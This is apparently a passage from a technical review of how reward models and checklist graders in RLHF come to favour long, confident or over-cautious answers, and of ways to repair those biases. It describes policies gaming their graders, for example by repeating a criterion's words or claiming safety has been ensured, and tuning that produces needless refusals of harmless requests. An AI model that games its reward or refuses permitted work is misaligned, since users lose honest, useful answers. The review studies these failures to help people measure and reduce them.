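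Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the items that the grader had newly begun to accept and calculated the share that all three judges rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

The graders made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They accepted answers that met only part of an item, credited claims the answer only implied, and accepted a general mention of the topic in place of the specific claim. On the ankle checklist, the first mistake would be accepting "get an X-ray if walking hurts" for the item about four steps. Each mistake rewards the policy for mentioning many subjects without being exact about any of them.

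A stronger grader reduced these mistakes but didn't solve the problem. On medical questions, judges who used the checklist preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger grader on 85.8% of prompts. Without the checklist, the same judges preferred the *untrained* model's answers on 78.4%. The next table shows how the judges' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed during training.

| Quality | Change after training |
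|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the checklists' content is responsible. About 90% of the weight was on items that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and 8.6% was on items that check whether claims are true or whether something is absent. During training, the share of "contains" items that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other items they satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became much longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

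This evidence is correlational. The researchers did not retrain the model with the weights changed or with more items on what to avoid, and they ran each setup only once. The judges without a checklist might also undervalue thorough medical answers.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes that last explanation less likely. Its trained policy wrote four times as much as the untrained model. Its scores rose on the criteria that reward coverage and fell on criteria written by physicians, which the training had not used. The same judge scored the same answers against both sets, so the difference must come from the criteria. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria.

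The damage varied by subject, however. In the main comparison, averaged over three training runs, two judges without a checklist preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. In separate results for other subjects, the judges disagreed about science, but both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing. Broad coverage may do less harm in dialogue and writing, or the checklists may have suited those tasks better.

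Developers can watch for this during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from another model family regrade the policy's answers every 20 steps and tracks the share of items that only the training judge accepts. This detects when the training judge is too generous, but not omissions from the checklist, because both judges use the same one.

### Effects on length, fluency and refusal

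Checklists can reduce length bias in labels and still make a policy's answers longer. In *RubricBench*, human checklists helped raters choose the better answer in pairs where the rejected answer was often longer. Those answers had not been optimized against the checklist, whereas a policy's answers are during training. If most items reward content, the policy can easily earn points by adding text, even when the grader has no length bias.

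Small changes in wording can reverse the incentive. Suppose the ankle checklist had another item, "answers in under 150 words", which only the short answer meets. The short and long answers would tie at 0.91 if the item were tagged Optional, with a weight of 0.3, but the short answer would lead by 0.92 to 0.81 if it were tagged Important, with a weight of 0.7. The same item would penalize a longer answer to a user who needed one, and it would do nothing about the antibiotics.

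The results for fluency depend more on who writes the criteria. Good checklists helped Kawabata and Sugawara's raters resist stylish wrong answers, and poor ones made them worse at it. As the missing interest rate example shows, a checklist can also reward false confidence if its items assume a definite answer exists. In training, a policy can satisfy an item for clear headings by adding headings to everything. Shan and Shao also describe policies that repeat a criterion's words without doing what it requires, for example by adding a claim that safety has been ensured.

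Explicit criteria seem more likely to discourage refusal than encourage it, because a refusal contains little of what most rubric items require. On the safety questions in *RubricBench*, raters were right only about 25% to 39% of the time with model-written checklists, against roughly 90% with human-written ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' failure to include items that call for a refusal. Training on these ratings would make a policy answer requests it should decline. The test had only about 80 safety pairs and provides little evidence about harmless requests that sound dangerous.

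A checklist with many safety items could have the opposite effect. Shan and Shao warn that a policy may become less helpful by refusing valid requests to satisfy a safety criterion. But if the safety items require warnings, the policy can meet them by adding standard disclaimers to a full answer. A test that counts refusals would then show an improvement, even though users would get longer and needlessly cautious answers.

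Explicit criteria therefore work best against faults that their authors foresaw, and tuning can move the problem to whatever the list leaves out.

### Whether the results apply to people

Human raters might respond differently to the same wording. In the Sparrow project, narrow rules helped people agree on whether a chatbot had done harm, while in *AIR* the narrowest questions produced the worst model after training. The projects measured different things, but people may also need more guidance than a model that has already learned from a lot of human feedback. A 20-item checklist also takes a person much longer to apply, leaving less time to check facts.

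Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared how models and people rated school essays and answers to instructions. They gave the models either the rubric people had used or an edited version with extra context and three scored examples, and had them judge each criterion separately. Agreement here means Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two raters put the essays in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

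On one set of argumentative essays, the edits raised GPT-4o's agreement with people about the quality of ideas to 0.55, from 0.47 when it judged each criterion separately under the original wording. For Llama 3.1 70B, the same edits lowered agreement about word choice from 0.55 to 0.51. Wording that helps one model may not help another, so a developer can't assume that it will help people. Huynh and colleagues gave the edited rubrics only to models, so their results don't show how people's scores would have changed.

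Models can probably stand in for people better on narrow questions of fact than on overall quality. Mahmoud and colleagues used three model judges, which matched medical and scientific experts on individual checklist items about as well as the experts matched each other. Huynh and colleagues found that models agreed more with people where people agreed among themselves. People disagree most in their preferences about length and tone, so a test on model raters is least informative about those preferences.

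A person who strictly follows a checklist weighted toward things an answer should contain will reward extra coverage, just as a model does. Even in HealthBench, whose criteria were written by physicians, about 76% of the weight is on such things. If the person also gives an overall verdict, they can mark down a 10,000-character answer about a baby's fever, but only if the instructions allow that verdict to count.

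## Correcting a bias without creating another

A developer who finds that a reward model favours long answers can change the preference data, the loss, the trained reward model or the reward used in tuning. Each fix depends on an assumption about the bias.

| Where the repair acts | Typical repair | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Even out how often the longer answer wins | Long answers win more often than their quality deserves |
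| Loss | Fit length and quality as separate parts of the score | Training can tell the two apart |
| Trained reward model | Subtract the effect of length, or suppress the neurons that track it | The bias has a stable form that the developer can measure |
| Tuning | Charge the policy for every token | Extra length costs the user the same on every prompt |

### Balancing the data

Length-balanced sampling changes how often the longer answer wins in the training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, split the pairs into those where the chosen answer is at least as long as the rejected one (a share f₊ of the data) and those where it is shorter (f₋). They then draw the first kind with frequency

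e^(f₊/τ) / (e^(f₊/τ) + e^(f₋/τ))

where τ controls the balancing. With τ at 1, a split of 60% to 40% becomes about 55% to 45%, and larger values bring it closer to even. But with τ below about 0.5 the formula makes the imbalance worse. At 0.1, the split would be 88% to 12%.

If longer answers won because they explained more, balancing the data discards evidence that explanation is valuable. Tie training, relabelling, counterfactual pairs and added examples of bad refusals also change the data, but they add new evidence about a feature. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee apply the counterfactual approach to length, using pairs designed to separate content from verbosity.

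### Separating length from quality

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also put a length penalty into the reward model's loss. They assume that the score is the sum of a quality part and a length part, and that the length part is a constant ρ times the number of tokens. For each pair the loss is

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − ρ × (length of chosen − length of rejected) )

The method subtracts the same length penalty, ρ per token, from the model's reward r both in training and when comparing answers. It therefore compares answers using exactly the quantity that training fitted to the labels. A flexible enough reward model could raise r by ρ for every extra token and end up with the same length bias as an ordinary one, so the penalty helps only if training ends before r fully offsets it. A developer could avoid this problem by adding the length term in the loss and leaving it out of the final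 score. The term would then account for some of the raters' preference for length, and r would not have to.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes ODIN, a 2024 method that corrects for length using the same design that *From Lists to Emojis* uses to correct for bold type and lists. The reward model has two heads, or final layers, one for length and one for quality, and developers tune the policy against the quality head alone. In tests by ODIN's creators, the quality head's correlation with length fell to nearly zero with little loss of accuracy, and the tuned policies did better at a given length.

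However, thorough answers tend to be long, so the length head can capture some of the reward for thoroughness. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tested both balancing and separate heads. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, both methods reduced the correlation between score and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

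Balancing lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. The policy tuned with the balanced reward model wrote 125 tokens on average, compared with 198 before tuning, and it lost 45% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o and won 25%. Bu and colleagues propose an adaptive correction instead, because length legitimately matters for some requests. A question about the capital of Peru needs a shorter answer than one about how to contest a parking fine, and a correction that makes scores independent of length doesn't account for that difference.

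### Subtracting length from the scores

A developer can also leave the reward model as it is and adjust its scores. The simplest adjustment is a length penalty:

adjusted score = r − α × length

With α at 0.001 per character, a common setting, an extra 500 characters lower an answer's score by half a point. If the reward model had scored two answers equally and one was 500 characters longer, the shorter one would then have a predicted win rate of 62%.

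A fixed penalty per character assumes that the bias grows linearly with length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues criticize that assumption in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* and fit a curve instead. Their work suggests that scores rise with length up to roughly 100 tokens and then level off, in which case a linear penalty would lower the scores of long answers too much.

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) use a large set of answers to estimate the average score at each length, then subtract that average from each answer's score. This assumes that an answer's true quality is unrelated to its length. The calibration raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 2.93 points across 33 reward models, and policies trained on the calibrated scores had higher length-controlled win rates.

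Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the calibration method with five reward models. They generated 64 answers to each prompt and compared each model's highest-scoring answer before and after calibration. Across all prompts together, the average correlation between score and length, ignoring sign, fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But calibration also corrects for differences between prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, where the correlation matters more for tuning, the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

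The table shows the correlation among answers to the same prompt and how often the repaired model's picks beat the original's, after controlling for length. It also includes Fein and colleagues' method of removing a direction from the model's internal representation.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After removing a direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, removing a direction |
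|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, three reward models that had favoured longer answers favoured shorter ones. AllenAI's model already favoured shorter answers, and calibration made this preference stronger. Its accuracy in choosing answers to mathematics problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

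Removing a direction worked better than calibration for four of the five models, but Lamparth and Fein helped develop that method and did not tune calibration for each reward model. Most differences in win rate are small. AllenAI's model got worse under both repairs, which is consistent with its having no preference for length to remove.

### Suppressing neurons at scoring time

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, target five features at once: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the user's wording, exclamation marks and bold type. Their method, CIRM, uses 500 examples to find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each feature, positively or negatively. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, CIRM sets those neurons to their median values, so they can't cause differences between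 scores. They make up less than 2% of all neurons.

Shinoda and colleagues used RM-Bench to compare CIRM against a length penalty and against Huang and colleagues' calibration. In its Easy part, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one, and in its Hard part the reverse is true. The table gives accuracy for two reward models.

| Reward model and repair | Easy | Hard | Overall |
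|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, unrepaired | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM, calibration | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| GRM, CIRM | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| FsfairX, unrepaired | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX, calibration | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Calibration reversed FsfairX's bias, and the model then did much better when the correct answer was the plain one. Its overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so a developer who looked only at that number would have missed the reversal. CIRM avoided such swings, but mostly because it changed little. It gained 1.9 points on the Hard part with GRM and lost 0.8 with FsfairX.

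Shinoda and colleagues had the repaired reward models label training pairs for two language models, in four combinations. With CIRM, length-controlled win rates rose by 0.4 to 4.4 points and answers stayed about the same length. With the length penalty, length-controlled win rates rose by 2.8 to 7.0 points and answers became 17% to 28% shorter, but ordinary win rates fell by 2.9 to 7.3 points. Whether the penalty was an improvement depends on whether the judge was right to value the removed text.

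CIRM selects neurons to suppress solely by their correlation with features such as length, so it may suppress neurons that also carry information about how complete an answer is. The five features it covers don't include confidence, flattery or refusal, and the benchmark scores don't show whether suppressing the neurons changed how much the reward model favours confident, flattering or refusing answers.

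### Reweighting the pairs that teach the bias

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues use a trained reward model to decide how much each training pair should count, then train a new one. They started with a Gemma 2 9B reward model and 74,508 preference pairs. They sampled many versions of the model with slightly different parameters, and recorded each version's loss on the training pairs and on the parts of RM-Bench. If versions that do better on a certain pair also tend to do better on the Hard part, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. The estimated effect, called a susceptibility, is

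susceptibility = −Cov( loss on a part of the test, loss on the pair − average training loss )

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. From these numbers the researchers calculated weights meant to raise the loss on Easy pairs and lower it on Hard ones. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

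Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the Hard part but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the Easy part, and overall accuracy barely changed. The reward model did much worse on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where it should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal, than on other prompts. Its accuracy on the Easy pairs for these requests fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The correction for length and formatting had nearly erased its preference for answering over needless refusal.

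The researchers traced much of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs teach a reward model to penalize refusals, but they also appear to favor longer answers. The new weights had cut the pairs' average influence to about a quarter and reversed the labels of 27% of them. When the researchers restored these pairs to full weight and retrained, the 44-point drop shrank to 13 points and the model kept its gain on the Hard part.

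A more detailed target, with separate goals for each subject, almost eliminated the drop. But it gained less on the Hard part (10.2 points instead of 14.2) and lost more on RewardBench 2 (4.3 points instead of 1.4). Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to calculate the weights and to measure the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither is a fully independent test. They did not tune a policy against the repaired models. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end processors, although the same weights also worked well for a smaller and a larger Gemma model.

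### A length penalty during tuning

Lamparth and colleagues tested what a length penalty does to the policy itself. They tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps against a recent Skywork reward model, using

reward = r − λ × tokens / 100

With λ at 8, every 100 tokens deducted 8 points. The table gives averages over four training runs at each λ value (0, 4 and 8). TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test. Stated confidence is the probability the model gave that its TriviaQA answer was right.

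| Measure | Before tuning | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

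The penalty shortened the answers, but with λ at 8 the model was more confident and more often wrong. Tuning without the penalty left confidence and error rate unchanged, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Neither MMLU accuracy nor sycophancy, measured by how often the model gave up an answer under pressure, changed significantly. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success without noticing the rise in confidence and errors.

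Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty shifted optimization from length to confidence. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence that the penalty did harm. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 points of that increase came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The researchers did not check whether the reward model scored confident answers higher during tuning. They also tested only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The accuracy at λ = 8 is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 52%.

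### How one bias can replace another

Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for a failure in which a repair reduces the reward for one spurious feature and tuning then exploits others correlated with it. This can happen only if the reward model rewards several spurious features and those features tend to occur together, or to exclude one another, in answers.

A simplified version of their mathematics shows how it works. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution. If the developer removes length from the reward, the tuned policy changes by

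change in confidence = −c₁ / β

change in quality = −c₂ / β

where c₁ is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting policy's answers, c₂ is the correlation between length and quality, and β is the price of drift. Suppose longer answers hedge more (c₁ = −0.5) and are somewhat better (c₂ = 0.3). With β at 4, the repair raises confidence by 0.125 standard deviations and lowers quality by 0.075. The reward for confidence is the same as before, but the reward for length had been working against it by favouring hedged answers.

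The researchers sort the outcomes of a repair by comparing policies tuned with and without it.

| Quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

By this definition, any change in another spurious feature counts, even a decrease. A repair that lowered quality and also made a model less flattering would be a harmful substitution, even though flattery would not have replaced length.

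The researchers also prove that a test on a fixed set of answers can't always distinguish these outcomes. They construct four starting policies that differ only in how length correlates with the other features. The same reward model and repair get identical scores on the fixed answers in all four cases, even if the test includes each answer's true quality. After tuning, the four cases result in a successful repair, a contaminated success, a harmful substitution and an overcorrection. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

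There are some signs elsewhere of one bias replacing another. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues in which a policy tuned with a length penalty still got worse late in training, this time through overcautious refusals. Miao and colleagues gave examples but did not compare the number of refusals with that of a policy tuned without the penalty. The result is plausible because short refusals incur little length penalty.

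Favouring shorter answers could also favour flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. This is only a correlation, and the tuning experiment found no increase in sycophancy. However, that experiment measured whether the model gave in to objections, not whether it endorsed bad behaviour.

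### Repeated rounds of tuning

When developers repeatedly tune a policy on its own new answers, a small preference can grow with each round, as happened with bold type and lists. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, try to keep the mix of preferred features constant instead of penalizing any one of them.

They had GPT-4o read 10,000 labelled pairs and infer which features explained each choice, using five options in each of five areas: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. The style options included clarity, conciseness and format. They then trained a classifier to predict the right features for a new request, and adjusted its predictions so that each feature appeared as often as in the original data. They used a system prompt to tell the policy which features to aim for. If conciseness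 explained a tenth of the original style preferences, they would tell the policy to aim for it on a tenth of the new requests.

After four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote answers averaging 1,187 characters, compared with 1,709 for ordinary repeated DPO and 1,689 for repeated DPO with a length penalty. Its length-controlled win rate was 15.2%, compared with 13.1% for ordinary repeated DPO and 12.2% with the length penalty. The repeated DPO runs also had a drift penalty only a tenth as strong, which may explain some of the difference in length but can't explain all of it, because another method with the same drift penalty as the new one reached 2,412 characters.

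The model's score rose from 0.47 to 0.73 on a test of harmlessness and from 0.63 to 0.81 on honesty, while both scores fell under the older methods. Kim and colleagues measured which of two existing answers the model favoured, so the scores don't show that its own answers became more honest. The method also assumes that the original mix of preferences is worth keeping. If raters had rewarded needless caution from the start, the system prompts would still instruct the model to be needlessly cautious.

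### What a test of a repair should report

None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reports enough to show that it removed a bias without causing another problem. Five show lower quality in at least one setting, though for two of them this appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues re-tested them. Twelve of the others report that the tuned policy improved, but do not report how the other spurious features changed.

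To test a repair, the developer should tune one policy with it and one without, then compare their answers to the same prompts, starting with the feature the repair targets. Where full tuning takes too much compute, picking the best of many answers can substitute for it. The developer should repeat the comparison from at least two different language models, because the outcome depends on which features tend to occur together in the starting model's answers.

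The test should also cover features that the repair doesn't target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The results from *Patterning in Practice* are a good reason to also test for refusals of harmless requests, even when the repair targets only length.

Developers need to measure quality with something that doesn't share the reward model's criteria, such as factual questions with known answers or human raters who have time to check. One benchmark isn't enough, since the damage showed up on TriviaQA but not on MMLU. If quality falls, the developer can try weaker versions of the repair. If quality then improves at half strength, the original repair was too strong. A loss at every strength suggests that the repair is removing something users need.

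Developers should also report the spread of scores before and after the repair. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on tuning as doubling the drift penalty. A policy could then write shorter answers only because it had learned less from the reward model.
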